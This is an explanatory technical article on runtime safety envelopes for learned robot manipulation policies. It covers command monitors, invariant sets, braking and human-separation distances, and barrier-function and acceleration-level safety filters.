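# Runtime safety envelopes for learned robot manipulation policies

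## Where the monitor sits between the policy and the motors

A runtime safety envelope limits a robot's motion to a set of states and commands that engineers have declared permitted. Industrial arms have long had such limits, but their commands used to come from programs that an engineer could read line by line. More and more arms now take their commands from a learned policy, a trained neural network that maps camera images and robot readings to motion commands, which nobody can read that way. Engineers therefore put a small separate program, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor checks each command against the envelope and changes or blocks any command that falls outside it.

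The monitor sits in the same place whether the learned policy does a single task, such as seating one type of connector, or is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that also takes an instruction in words. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a recent VLA from Google DeepMind that controls whole humanoids as well as two-armed robots with simple grippers.

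### One command, from camera to torque

Plugging a charger into a socket is a useful example because it requires both sub-millimetre precision and physical contact. *USER* (2026), which describes a system for training policies on physical robots, includes one such set-up. A desktop camera supplies a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The policy combines the image with readings from the arm and outputs a target position and orientation for the gripper ten times a second.

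A low-level controller converts the target position into torques that the motors can apply. A thousand times a second (1 kHz), it compares the target with the measured position and computes a force that pulls the gripper towards the target, much as a damped spring would. Engineers call this impedance control. The controller then uses the Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint motion to gripper motion, to convert the force into a torque for each of the arm's seven joints. At these rates, it runs 100 cycles for every command from the policy. *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of how controller settings affect policy learning, describes the last step on a similar arm, where the 1 kHz loop clamps each torque to the joint's limit and restricts its change to at most 990 newton-metres per second, or about one newton-metre per cycle.

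Policy and controller rates vary between set-ups. *InsertAnything* (2026) runs an insertion policy at 15 Hz above a 1 kHz controller, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Leverage Compliance*, assemble connectors with a 10 Hz policy and a 100 Hz controller that yields to contact forces. Large models are slower. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) puts most vision-language-action models at 3 to 10 Hz, while industrial controllers need fresh input at 500 Hz or more. Because of this gap in rates, the policy and controller often run on separate computers. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), one computer runs the 1 kHz loop on a real-time operating system and another runs the policy.

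To bridge the gap, most VLAs issue an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot executes before the policy receives a new image. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) calls chunking the de facto standard for camera-driven policies that learn from demonstrations. In *ChunkVLA-AM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a VLA to an arm meant to retrieve parts from 3D printers. Each request returns eight actions, and the arm carries out all eight before the camera takes the next picture. One action can move the gripper up to 5 mm along each axis, so a full chunk can move it up to 4 cm along an axis based on one image. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that the physical state may already have changed by the time the robot executes an action. If someone nudges the socket just after the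 picture, the arm still moves toward the old position for the rest of the chunk.

The monitor intercepts each command after the policy produces it and before it becomes torque. In the charger task, the natural envelope is the bounding box that confines the workspace, with listed dimensions of 2 by 2 by 5.5 cm and a rotation limit of π/9 radians (20 degrees). If glare on the camera causes the policy to output a target 3 cm to one side of the box, the monitor can clip the command, replacing it with a nearby permitted one (here, a point on the face of the box), or reject it and execute a fallback, usually a stop.

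In practice engineers often split the checks between two levels of the stack. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, part of the documentation for the commercial robot software MoveIt Pro, puts joint-limit and collision checks on each chunk before it reaches the controller, which stops the motion if measured force crosses a threshold. A program that has the whole chunk and a model of the scene can reject a motion before it begins, but unexpected contact shows up only in the force readings, so the check for it has to run in a fast loop.

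### Why engineers check the commands and not the policy

Verifying a policy means proving that it will never do some specified thing, whatever input it receives. The charger camera's image alone contains 49,152 numbers, and the proof would have to cover every image the camera could produce. It would also have to cover how the arm, charger and socket respond to each command, because that response determines the next image.

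*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys what existing verification tools can do. One family propagates a set of possible starting states through the network and a model of the robot to compute bounds on where the robot can end up. These tools need a highly accurate model of the physical system, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated problems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many verification tools accept only feedforward networks of modest depth. Current robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which such tools still largely cannot analyze, although the survey cites some first attempts.

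A monitor is a much easier object. The core of the one that Liu and colleagues use consists of four conditions:

p + Δp ∈ B,  z + Δz ≥ z_min,  max |Δp| ≤ 5 mm,  max |Δr| ≤ 0.05 rad

Here p is the gripper's current position and z its height, Δp and Δr are the requested changes in position and orientation, B is the allowed workspace, and z_min is the minimum clearance above the printer's build plate. If an action fails any of these conditions, the monitor rejects it, discards the rest of the chunk, and either requests a new chunk or halts. An engineer can read the conditions, test values on both sides of every boundary, and know how the monitor will treat a command from any network. This work still applies after a change of policy. PickNik designed its interface so that a customer can swap models without changing the execution side.

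These checks are easy to run, but they establish only modest claims. Liu and colleagues warn against reading their 5 mm and 0.05 radian thresholds as safety guarantees, because the thresholds cap the size of a command and physical safety still depends on contact monitoring and emergency stops. A badly placed workspace box would allow unsafe positions, and so would a well-placed one if the arm reached its edge too fast to stop. Control engineers therefore look for invariant sets, which are sets of states where some available command can always keep the robot inside the set. They also need a fallback they trust more than the policy, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture.

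### The simplest checks

UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, deployment documentation for a robot-learning toolkit, lists the checks that should run between any policy and a motor driver. The basic checks recur across the systems described above, with different settings.

- Finite values: the monitor rejects a command that contains an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero). This check has to come first. Every ordinary comparison with NaN comes out false, so a program that asks only whether a value exceeds the limit will let NaN through.
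- Joint range: the monitor holds each joint target within the joint's limits. PickNik's *ros2_control in MoveIt Pro* describes controllers for streamed velocity commands that also look ahead. In each cycle they work out whether the hardest possible stop, started now, would carry a joint past its limit, and if so they stop early.
- Change per step: a cap on how far one command can move the arm. The 5 mm of Liu and colleagues is typical. Wang and colleagues get the same figure by construction, since their policy outputs numbers between −1 and 1 and the software multiplies them by 5 mm.
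- Rate limit: a cap on how fast the outgoing command can change over time. UniLabSim applies it after the clamps, so that a sudden correction does not itself reach the motors as a jump.
- Watchdog: a timer that triggers a safe response when commands stop arriving. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes software for running robot agents, gives the reason for it: checks on commands cannot detect a stalled process or a broken network connection, because then there is no command to check.

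None of these is sufficient alone. For example, the cap on change per step permits the 4 cm of travel per chunk worked out earlier, which is twice the width of the charger task's box. Only a limit on position keeps many small permitted steps from adding up to a large prohibited movement. Tight caps also reduce performance. Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation*, a guide to driving the company's arms by hand, starts new users with a low cap on each movement and warns that the motion may be less smooth.

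Watchdogs differ in what they do when they fire. PickNik's streaming controllers brake to a stop after 0.2 seconds without a command. UniLabSim allows the controller to hold the last safe target. Wang and colleagues set the policy's contribution to zero after ten controller cycles, nominally a tenth of a second, while the controller keeps yielding to contact forces. For insertion, zeroing the policy's contribution looks better than holding a target. A connector may be jammed against the rim of its socket when the commands stop, and an arm that holds its target would keep pressing.

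Engineers can test all of this without the policy. UniLabSim recommends three trials before anyone connects a motor: injecting a NaN to confirm that it is rejected, injecting an out-of-range target to confirm that it is clamped, and cutting the command feed mid-run to confirm that the controller enters its safe state.

Even a monitor that passes every trial covers only what its designers gave it to check. MoveIt Pro only clamps a gripper on the basic type of controller to its mechanical range, so the policy can open the gripper while it is holding a part. The collision check misses obstacles that aren't in the scene model. As PickNik puts it, "no check can tell whether the policy is about to do something reasonable".

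### Safety training, failure detectors and emergency stops

Several other measures also make robots with learned policies safer, and it is easy to mistake them for a monitor.

Safety training changes the policy itself. Wang and colleagues trained their connector policy with a penalty for continuing to push against high sideways force. The penalty begins at 2 newtons and reaches full strength at 3. Across four assembly tasks the policy succeeded 94% of the time, and in successful trials the peak forces averaged about 30% lower than those of the comparison method. This is a real gain in safety, but the 3 newton threshold only shaped rewards during training. Nothing in the running system stops the arm when the force reaches it, and Wang and colleagues state that their method imposes no hard force constraints. The same caution applies to learned behaviour that resembles a safety function. Google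 DeepMind explains in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that it designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering the area, but that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Safety-rated equipment meets a functional-safety standard, with a stated limit on dangerous failures per hour. An engineer may be able to establish such a limit for a simple presence sensor and a relay, but using a large network to interpret camera images brings back the problem of verifying the network.

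Like a monitor, a failure detector does not alter the policy, but it tries to predict whether the task is going wrong. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) developed one with two parts. The first compares the overlapping portions of successive action chunks and raises an alarm when the planned actions keep changing. The second uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. Manganaris and colleagues class both failure detectors and rule-based monitors as run-time monitoring, which can cause confusion.

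The 3D-printing system shows why safety checks and failure detectors are not interchangeable. It completed 39 of 42 transfers, and in the other three the arm released the object at a poorly controlled height and it toppled. None of the published checks covers the height at which the gripper may open, so a release from too high could pass them all. A failure detector might have caught such a release. But a detector makes statistical judgements, with both false alarms and missed failures, so it cannot support a claim that the arm never leaves its workspace.

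An emergency stop is cruder than either. A person presses a button, and a physical circuit removes power from the drives without going through the software. PickNik notes that the stop button in its web interface is not an emergency stop, because it works only while the software is running. The weakness of an emergency stop is that somebody has to be watching. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that the button suits a closed site such as a factory or laboratory, but is much less suitable in a home or café, where people are close to the robot all the time. A monitor needs no observer but does need working software, so a sensible installation has both a monitor and an emergency stop.

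### A current example

*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, lists text, images and robot readings as inputs and "robot actions as numerical values" as the output. The company evaluated the model for collision rates and motion quality, among other things, but still recommends that users put low-level controllers beneath it for collision-free motion planning, balance and force control, along with hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms. It also recommends a separate reasoning model above the VLA to judge whether requests are semantically safe. In a 2025 release post, the company said it used the same arrangement itself, with safety-critical controllers executing the model's actions.

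The reasoning model is there because an envelope covers only part of what people mean by safety. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes action safety, which concerns physical limits, from whether an action is appropriate in its context and whether it matches what people intend and expect. An arm that slowly hands someone a knife blade first, well inside its workspace, violates no limit on position or speed. The model card does not specify the envelope's physical limits. The people who install the robot have to set them, because a single model may drive many different arms and the limits depend on the arm, the tool and the room.

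## What makes an envelope safe

An envelope is a set of permitted pairs (x, u), where x is the robot's state and u is a command. The state includes velocities as well as positions, because an arm at rest and an arm moving through the same pose need different limits. An envelope is unsafe if the arm can stay within it and still reach a state from which every available command leads outside. It is easy to write an envelope that has this flaw but looks reasonable.

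### Not yet harmful is not the same as safe

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the system currently meets all its safety limits:

C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

Each φᵢ measures the room left before one limit, such as the distance between the tool and a wall. The safe set, C_S, is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

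A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. This property depends on the controller, and engineers cannot assume anything about what a learned policy will do. The invariant sets of the previous section therefore meet a weaker condition called control invariance, which means that some command always keeps the system inside the set, and the monitor can substitute that command if the policy outputs another. The largest control-invariant part of the constraint set is the viability kernel. In states inside the constraint set but outside the kernel, harm has not happened yet, but no command can prevent it.

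Nagumo's theorem gives a test for control invariance: at every point on the set's boundary, some command must move the state inward or along the boundary. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) applies this condition to camera-driven policies learned from demonstrations.

A plain position box is not invariant. A tool that reaches one face of the box moving outward at 0.5 m/s will leave the box whatever the command, because the motors can change its acceleration almost at once but its speed takes time to fall. Enlarging the box does not help, because the same thing happens at the new face. A position limit could be invariant on its own only if the arm could stop instantly.

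### The braking distance

Suppose a tool moves straight toward a wall at speed v, with distance d left to go. It can brake at 2 m/s², and the monitor takes 50 ms to react. The tool covers 0.05v metres before the brakes act, then v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres while braking. It can stop in time if

0.05v + v²/4 ≤ d

At 0.5 m/s the tool covers 25 mm during the reaction and 62.5 mm while braking, so it needs 87.5 mm in all. Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed at any distance:

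v_max = √(0.01 + 4d) − 0.1

At 20 mm from the wall, this comes to 0.2 m/s. A position check would also accept a tool moving at 0.5 m/s at that distance, and the tool would hit the wall before the brakes came on.

Strictly speaking, the invariant set is the slightly larger one where v²/4 ≤ d. On its boundary, full braking reduces v²/4 exactly as fast as d shrinks, so the state stays on the boundary until the tool stops at the wall. The 0.05v term makes the monitor act early enough that the state is still inside this set when the brakes come on.

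The calculation also assumes that the tool does not speed up during those 50 ms. If the policy can accelerate it at 2 m/s² during that time, a tool that starts at 0.5 m/s can reach 0.6 m/s and need 117.5 mm to stop. An envelope that limits speed and position therefore also needs an acceleration limit or a larger margin.

This also explains why some of the simple boxes in the previous section work fairly well. A policy that takes ten steps a second, each at most 5 mm, moves the robot at up to about 0.05 m/s along an axis. At that speed, with the brakes in this example, the robot would overshoot the box by about 3 mm.

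Commercial arms have similar limits built in. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives each joint a top speed that falls with the square root of the angle left before the joint's limit, less an offset, the same form as the formula above. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added functions to the 2011 text, including limits on stopping time and stopping distance. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* describes a controller that slows the arm so that it can always stop within the time and distance the installer has set.

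### A person who may walk in

People are harder to protect than walls because they move. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers complete installations, has a binding annex on the distance this requires. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula from the earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, whose requirements the new standard has largely absorbed:

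S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance, the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. The other terms are:

- S_h: how far the person moves before the robot has stopped
- S_r: how far the robot moves while the system reacts
- S_s: how far the robot moves while braking
- C: how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
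- Z_d: the uncertainty in the person's measured position
- Z_r: the uncertainty in the robot's own position

Svarny and colleagues calculated this distance for a seven-joint KUKA arm with a top speed of 1 m/s. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 seconds to stop. At the default walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.6 × 0.53 = 0.85 m in that time. The robot moves 0.1 m while reacting and 0.22 m while braking, when it averages half its top speed. C was zero because nobody could enter the workspace undetected, and Z_r was a tenth of a millimetre. Z_d was also zero at this stage because the team added allowances for the size of each body part later. The total is 1.17 m. They acknowledge that using the average speed is slightly less conservative than the specification requires. With the full 1 m/s throughout the stop, the distance would be 1.38 m.

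Nearly three quarters of the 1.17 m comes from the person's walking, so stopping the robot sooner shortens the distance more than reducing how far the robot moves. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m, before adding C and Z_d, for a Universal Robots arm that reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms. That figure looks optimistic because the 4 ms covers two cycles of the robot's control loop and leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone. The example also combines a speed of 5 m/s with a stopping distance of 50 mm, but an arm braking evenly from 5 m/s in 100 ms would travel 250 mm.

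The walking speed is also an assumption. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes a related standard, ISO 13855, which uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body but 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2 m/s, the distance the person covers in the KUKA case rises from 0.85 to 1.06 m. Someone who runs at the robot can still reach it before it stops. The method also allows someone who keeps walking to bump into a stationary arm, because it prohibits only contact with a moving robot.

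The same reasoning gives a speed limit that varies with distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, state the conventional rule, which in slightly different notation is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − D)) − aT − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration, T its reaction time and D a minimum distance to preserve. Setting v_h and D to zero gives back the formula for the wall. With the values that Parma and colleagues used (1.6 m/s, 2.5 m/s², 0.15 seconds and 0.25 m), the robot may approach at about 1 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and 0.56 m/s at 1 m. It must be stationary at 0.49 m.

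Many cells approximate this curve with zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell where a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a surrounding warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field. When someone is in the warning field, the robot's permitted speed rises linearly with distance, reaching the normal speed at the outer edge.

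### What engineers put in an envelope

The most basic limits apply to the arm itself, starting with joint ranges that keep it from hitting its mechanical stops. Joint speed limits keep stopping distances short, but engineers usually limit tool speed separately because tool speed also depends on how far the arm is reaching. A base joint turning at 1 radian per second moves a tool 0.8 m away at 0.8 m/s. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, every industrial robot application must have a reduced-speed function with a maximum of 250 mm/s. The tool in the braking example would need 28 mm to stop from that speed.

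Acceleration and torque limits protect the motors and gears and also determine whether the braking calculation is correct. An envelope that assumes braking at 2 m/s² stops being invariant if the arm can brake at only 1.5 m/s² with a heavy part in its gripper. From 0.5 m/s, the tool would then need 108 mm to stop instead of 87.5 mm.

Other limits depend on the room. Inside the workspace box, keep-out zones surround fixed objects such as a camera mast or a clamp. These limits have to cover the whole arm, since the elbow can hit a mast while the gripper is well clear of it. Keep-out zones are harder to check than boxes. A straight line between two points in a box stays inside the box, but a line between two permitted points can pass through a keep-out zone, so the monitor has to check the path as well as its end. Zones drawn once by hand protect against collisions with equipment that stays put,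 but avoiding loose objects requires a camera or another sensor.

Limits on the tool depend on the job. An engineer might cap the tilt of a gripper that carries open containers, or keep a screwdriver pointing away from the side where people stand. Grip force needs a maximum so that the fingers do not crush the part, and a minimum while the arm is carrying something, because dropping it is also dangerous.

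*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these limits on eight two-armed robot stations where AI coding agents trained policies without anyone watching. It restricted the arms' joint configurations and motions, and any violation ended the attempt and triggered an automatic reset. The grippers closed until they reached a torque limit, not to a fixed width. Because the force was bounded, misaligned insertions stalled harmlessly instead of breaking a part. Ending the attempt suits training, where a failed attempt matters little, but a production line would need a less disruptive response to minor violations. Universal Robots also lets installers limit the arm's momentum, its mechanical power and the force at the tool and elbow, which matter most when the task involves contact.

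Engineers can also remove some axes from the policy's control. A command for the gripper's position and orientation usually has six numbers, three for translation and three for rotation. If the task is to press parts straight down into a tray, the engineer can fix the two tilt angles and discard whatever the policy outputs for them. The policy then cannot tip the tool over, however wrong its outputs are, although the tool may still tilt slightly if an impedance controller yields to contact.

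Of these measures, only locking axes produces a subspace in the mathematical sense, so calling envelopes in general "safe subspaces" is loose usage. In a subspace, any multiple of a permitted command is also permitted. Commands with two rotations fixed at zero form a four-dimensional subspace of the six-dimensional command space. A 5 mm cap does not produce a subspace, because it allows a 4 mm step but not an 8 mm one. Most envelopes are bounded regions, often with one or two locked axes.

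### How large to make the envelope

An envelope permits harm if it is too loose and blocks the task if it is too tight. The box for the charger task in the previous section is 2 cm wide. If its faces were walls and the arm had the same brakes as in the example above, a tool in the middle would have 1 cm on either side and could move sideways at no more than 0.12 m/s. Halving the width would reduce the limit to 0.07 m/s.

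Insertion tasks create a more awkward conflict, because the goal is inside the obstacle. If engineers surround a socket with a keep-out zone and a 5 mm margin, the plug cannot go in. If they leave the socket out of the zone, the position limits no longer protect it, so a force limit has to. Xiao and colleagues made their permitted regions large enough for the task to succeed, which in one case was putting pins into holes 4 mm across.

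One compromise is to use a wide envelope while the arm carries a part across the cell and a narrow one near the socket. The arm must be inside the narrow envelope, in speed as well as position, before the monitor switches. If it arrives at 0.5 m/s in an envelope that allows 0.1 m/s, it is already in violation and may not have room to slow down.

Near people, caution mostly slows the robot down. Parma and colleagues ran simulations of 15,000 seconds each, in which an arm repeated a pick-and-place task next to recorded human movements. Under the conventional speed rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach, it completed 994. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of prediction, because the predictive controller could also dodge, while the conventional one had to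 stay on its path. The dodging took the arm far off course.

Better sensing can shrink the envelope without reducing protection. A system that measures only the distance from a person to the robot's base must assume the arm is fully stretched toward that person. Svarny and colleagues therefore added the arm's 0.8 m reach to their 1.17 m distance, giving 1.97 m before allowances for body size. When they tracked individual parts of the arm and the body, they no longer needed the extra 0.8 m. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that methods based on reachable sets, all the places the robot and the person could reach in a given time, let a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's pose. The smaller envelope therefore relies on more equipment working correctly, and the depth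 camera that Svarny and colleagues used was not safety-rated.

### Computing invariant sets for a whole arm

The viability kernel has a simple formula in the wall example, but usually not for a whole arm. The classical method divides the state space into a grid and starts with the cells that meet the safety limits. It repeatedly removes every cell from which all commands lead outside the remaining cells, until there are none left to remove. The cells that are left approximate the kernel.

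The grid becomes too large as joints are added. Each joint adds two dimensions, an angle and a speed, so a seven-joint arm has 14. With 12 grid points per dimension, three joints need about 3 million points and seven need more than a thousand trillion. In *VBOC*, La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) tried a related method on a simulated three-joint arm and had to use a grid this coarse to finish within six hours. The resulting speed limits were typically wrong by 4 radians per second, on joints with a top speed of 10.

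La Rocca and colleagues' own method computes points on the boundary directly. For a given pose and direction of motion, an optimizer finds the highest speed from which the arm can still stop without breaking a limit. This speed is enough to define the boundary for that pose and direction because, if the arm can hold itself up in every pose, any slower motion in the same direction is also safe. A neural network then learns to predict the top speed for other poses and directions. On the three-joint arm, its typical error was 0.18 radians per second.

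That is a large improvement, but an error that sets the limit too high admits states from which the arm cannot stop. La Rocca and colleagues warn that their sets are only approximately invariant and that the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of joints. They tested the method with joint limits but no obstacles, and their mathematics does not cover contact with perfectly rigid surfaces.

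Engineers of seven-joint arms therefore tend to accept conservative approximations, which exclude some safe states so that the set can be computed and checked. A common approximation treats each joint separately. Svarny and colleagues, for example, relied on the arm's low-level control loops to hide the interactions between joints, then solved the braking problem for each of the seven joints independently. For the limits to hold everywhere, the calculation for each joint has to use a deceleration that the joint can achieve in its worst pose with its heaviest load. If a joint can usually brake twice as hard, its assumed braking distance is usually twice as long as necessary.

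Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications* notes that most motion planners cannot represent a speed limit that changes with position, such as a braking curve, and suggests constant limits instead. For the first joint of one model, the suggested limits are 2.35 radians either side of centre and 2 radians per second. On a plot of speed against angle, these constant limits form a rectangle inside the curved limits.

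However, an invariant set may no longer be invariant after it is shrunk. A joint at the edge of the rectangle and moving outward at 2 radians per second will leave the rectangle whatever the next command is. The rectangle is useful for planning because the curved limits lie beyond it, so the joint has room to stop.

Another approach avoids computing the whole set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that small invariant sets are much easier to find than large ones. For an arm that can hold its own weight, the states in which it is stationary and clear of all obstacles form a small invariant set. The monitor can then test the current state by simulating a stop and checking that the arm comes to rest without breaking a limit. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes predictive safety filters that work on this principle. At each step, they plan a short backup trajectory into a small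 invariant set. These filters need more computation while the robot is moving, and their checks are only as accurate as the model that predicts the stop.

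## Clipping a command to the nearest permitted one

The simplest way for the monitor to replace a command outside the envelope is to clamp each axis separately. Suppose the policy outputs a velocity of (0.4, 0.1) m/s and the limit is 0.1 m/s on each axis. Clamping gives (0.1, 0.1), which is within both limits but changes the direction of motion from 14 to 45 degrees off the first axis. By the time the tool has moved 100 mm along that axis, it is 100 mm off to the side instead of 25 mm.

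Scaling the whole vector avoids this. The monitor divides both components by four, which brings the larger one down to its limit, and the resulting (0.1, 0.025) m/s points the same way as the request. *Allocation for Omnidirectional Aerial Robots* (2024) applies this rule to the joint speeds of a flying robot and describes it as well established for robot arms. Either result could count as the nearest permitted command. The clamped velocity is slightly closer to the request, differing by 0.30 m/s rather than 0.31 m/s, but only scaling keeps the tool on its path.

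Clamping by axis is nevertheless the default in some common software. LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, uses a controller that clips each component of an action to between −1 and 1. When *FreeSpeed* (2026) ran policies at twice their normal speed, 59.7% of the actions exceeded that range on at least one axis, compared with almost none at normal speed. The study widened the range so that clipping would not distort the actions, but engineers cannot do that when the range is a safety limit.

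*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) extended scaling to obstacles. Its monitor samples 1,024 sets of joint angles around the arm's current pose, checks each for collisions in a simulator, and adds flat boundaries to cut off the colliding poses until almost none remain inside the region. If the region is too small for the longest step in the requested direction, the monitor shortens all requests in that direction by the same proportion, even those that would have stayed inside. Moving only the commands that would leave the region to its boundary would often put the arm in near-collision poses, where it is hard for a policy to work. But shortening a command that runs mostly parallel to a surface also reduces its harmless motion along that surface.

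The guarantee is statistical. With the settings Beaudin and colleagues chose, there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of a region's volume is in collision. For a chunk of eight actions, the chance that at least one region exceeds that 2% is at most 4%. These figures apply to each region as a whole, not to the particular pose the policy picks, and they assume that obstacles stay almost still.

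### The barrier condition

A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for the most dangerous place in the workspace. A control barrier function lets the limit tighten gradually as the arm nears a boundary. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the monitor enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. As long as the condition holds, h stays above h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The safe set is therefore forward invariant.

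Many commands usually meet the condition. The monitor picks the one closest to the policy's request by solving

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For most robot models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command u, so this is a quadratic program (QP), which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Each additional limit adds an inequality. With a single limit, the monitor doesn't need a solver. It leaves a permitted request unchanged, and otherwise removes just enough of the part that points towards the boundary to satisfy the limit.

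For the wall in the previous section, we can define h as the tool's distance d from the wall. If the command sets the tool's speed v towards the wall, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 10 per second, the limit at 20 mm is 0.2 m/s, so the monitor cuts a requested 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s. It leaves any motion parallel to the wall unchanged. The direction changes, as it does with clamping, but here the change is useful because the tool can slide along the wall instead of stopping.

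The invariance argument assumes that the monitor updates the command continuously. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* gives the version for a monitor that works in steps. In this example, it requires α times the step length to be at most 1, so with α = 10 a step can last no more than 0.1 seconds. A monitor running at 1 kHz is well within this limit. If the monitor runs only when a 5 Hz policy issues a command, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, which is too long. It would allow 0.2 m/s for that whole step, which is 40 mm of travel towards a wall 20 mm away.

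### Where the filter permits too much speed

A more serious problem is that the limit v ≤ αd assumes the monitor can change the arm's speed instantly, but the arm in the previous section braked at 2 m/s² after a 50 ms delay. The table compares the speeds the filter permits with the highest speed from which this arm can stop.

| Distance to wall | Filter with α = 10 | Filter with α = 2 | Arm can stop from |
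|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 0.20 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 50 mm | 0.50 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| 100 mm | 1.00 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| 400 mm | 4.00 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 1.17 m/s |

At 20 mm from the wall, the filter with α = 10 permits exactly the highest speed the arm can stop from, so a slow test near the wall would suggest that the filter works. At 100 mm it permits 1.0 m/s, almost twice the speed the arm can stop from at that distance. A tool moving at 1.0 m/s there travels 50 mm before the brakes act and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

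To follow v = αd, the arm has to decelerate at αv. At 1.0 m/s that is 10 m/s², five times what its brakes can deliver. Lowering α from 10 to 2 reduces the required deceleration to 2 m/s², but the speed limit at 20 mm is then only 0.04 m/s, a fifth of what the brakes would allow. Engineers can avoid this trade-off by including the braking distance in h, or by having the monitor filter accelerations instead of speeds.

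### Filtering accelerations

An acceleration-level filter applies the barrier idea twice, once to the distance and once to the rate at which the distance shrinks. For the wall, a common form limits the acceleration a towards it to

a ≤ −λv + (λ²/4)d

where λ controls how late and how hard the filter brakes. With λ = 10 per second, a tool approaching at 1.0 m/s may not speed up once it is within 400 mm, and from there it has to slow down, gently at first. Its deceleration peaks at about 1.8 m/s², which this arm can manage, and it never crosses the wall. If the braking starts 50 ms late, the peak is about 1.9 m/s². Doubling λ would double the original peak to 3.7 m/s² and bring the trap back, so engineers still have to match λ to the brakes.

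*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou et al., 2026) describes such a filter, Acc-CBF-QP, for policies trained with reinforcement learning. The filter expresses limits on joint position, joint speed, torque and the distance between parts of the robot as linear inequalities in the joint accelerations, so a single QP can enforce them together. In each cycle, it converts the policy's target joint positions into torques using the same spring-and-damper rule as in training. An observer compares expected with measured motion to estimate outside forces and errors in the robot's model. The QP then selects permitted accelerations, which the filter converts back into torques for the motors.

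The QP can minimize either the change to the requested torques or the change to the accelerations those torques would produce. The two versions agree when no limit is active. On a physical humanoid, the torque version changed the policy's torques by 2.6 newton-metres on average, and the acceleration version changed them by 12.4. The acceleration version was no better at staying close to the requested accelerations, because it relies more heavily on the model of the robot's mass, which was inaccurate.

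Muraccioli and colleagues first tested the filter on a seven-joint Kinova arm, with a publicly available reaching policy running at 100 Hz and the filter at 1 kHz. As the arm moved back and forth between two targets 200 mm apart, its paths with and without the filter matched to within half a millimetre. They then started the arm from a pose not used as a starting point in training. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and the hardware shut down. With either version of the filter, the joint stayed within its range.

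The humanoid was harder because its official model differed from the real robot's mass by more than 8 kg. Its walking policy had already been through safety training but still broke limits 10 times a second on average, mostly torque limits. The torque version of the filter reduced this to 0.8 times a second and the acceleration version to 1.3. All the remaining violations were of joint speed limits, and there were none in simulation, where the model was almost exact.

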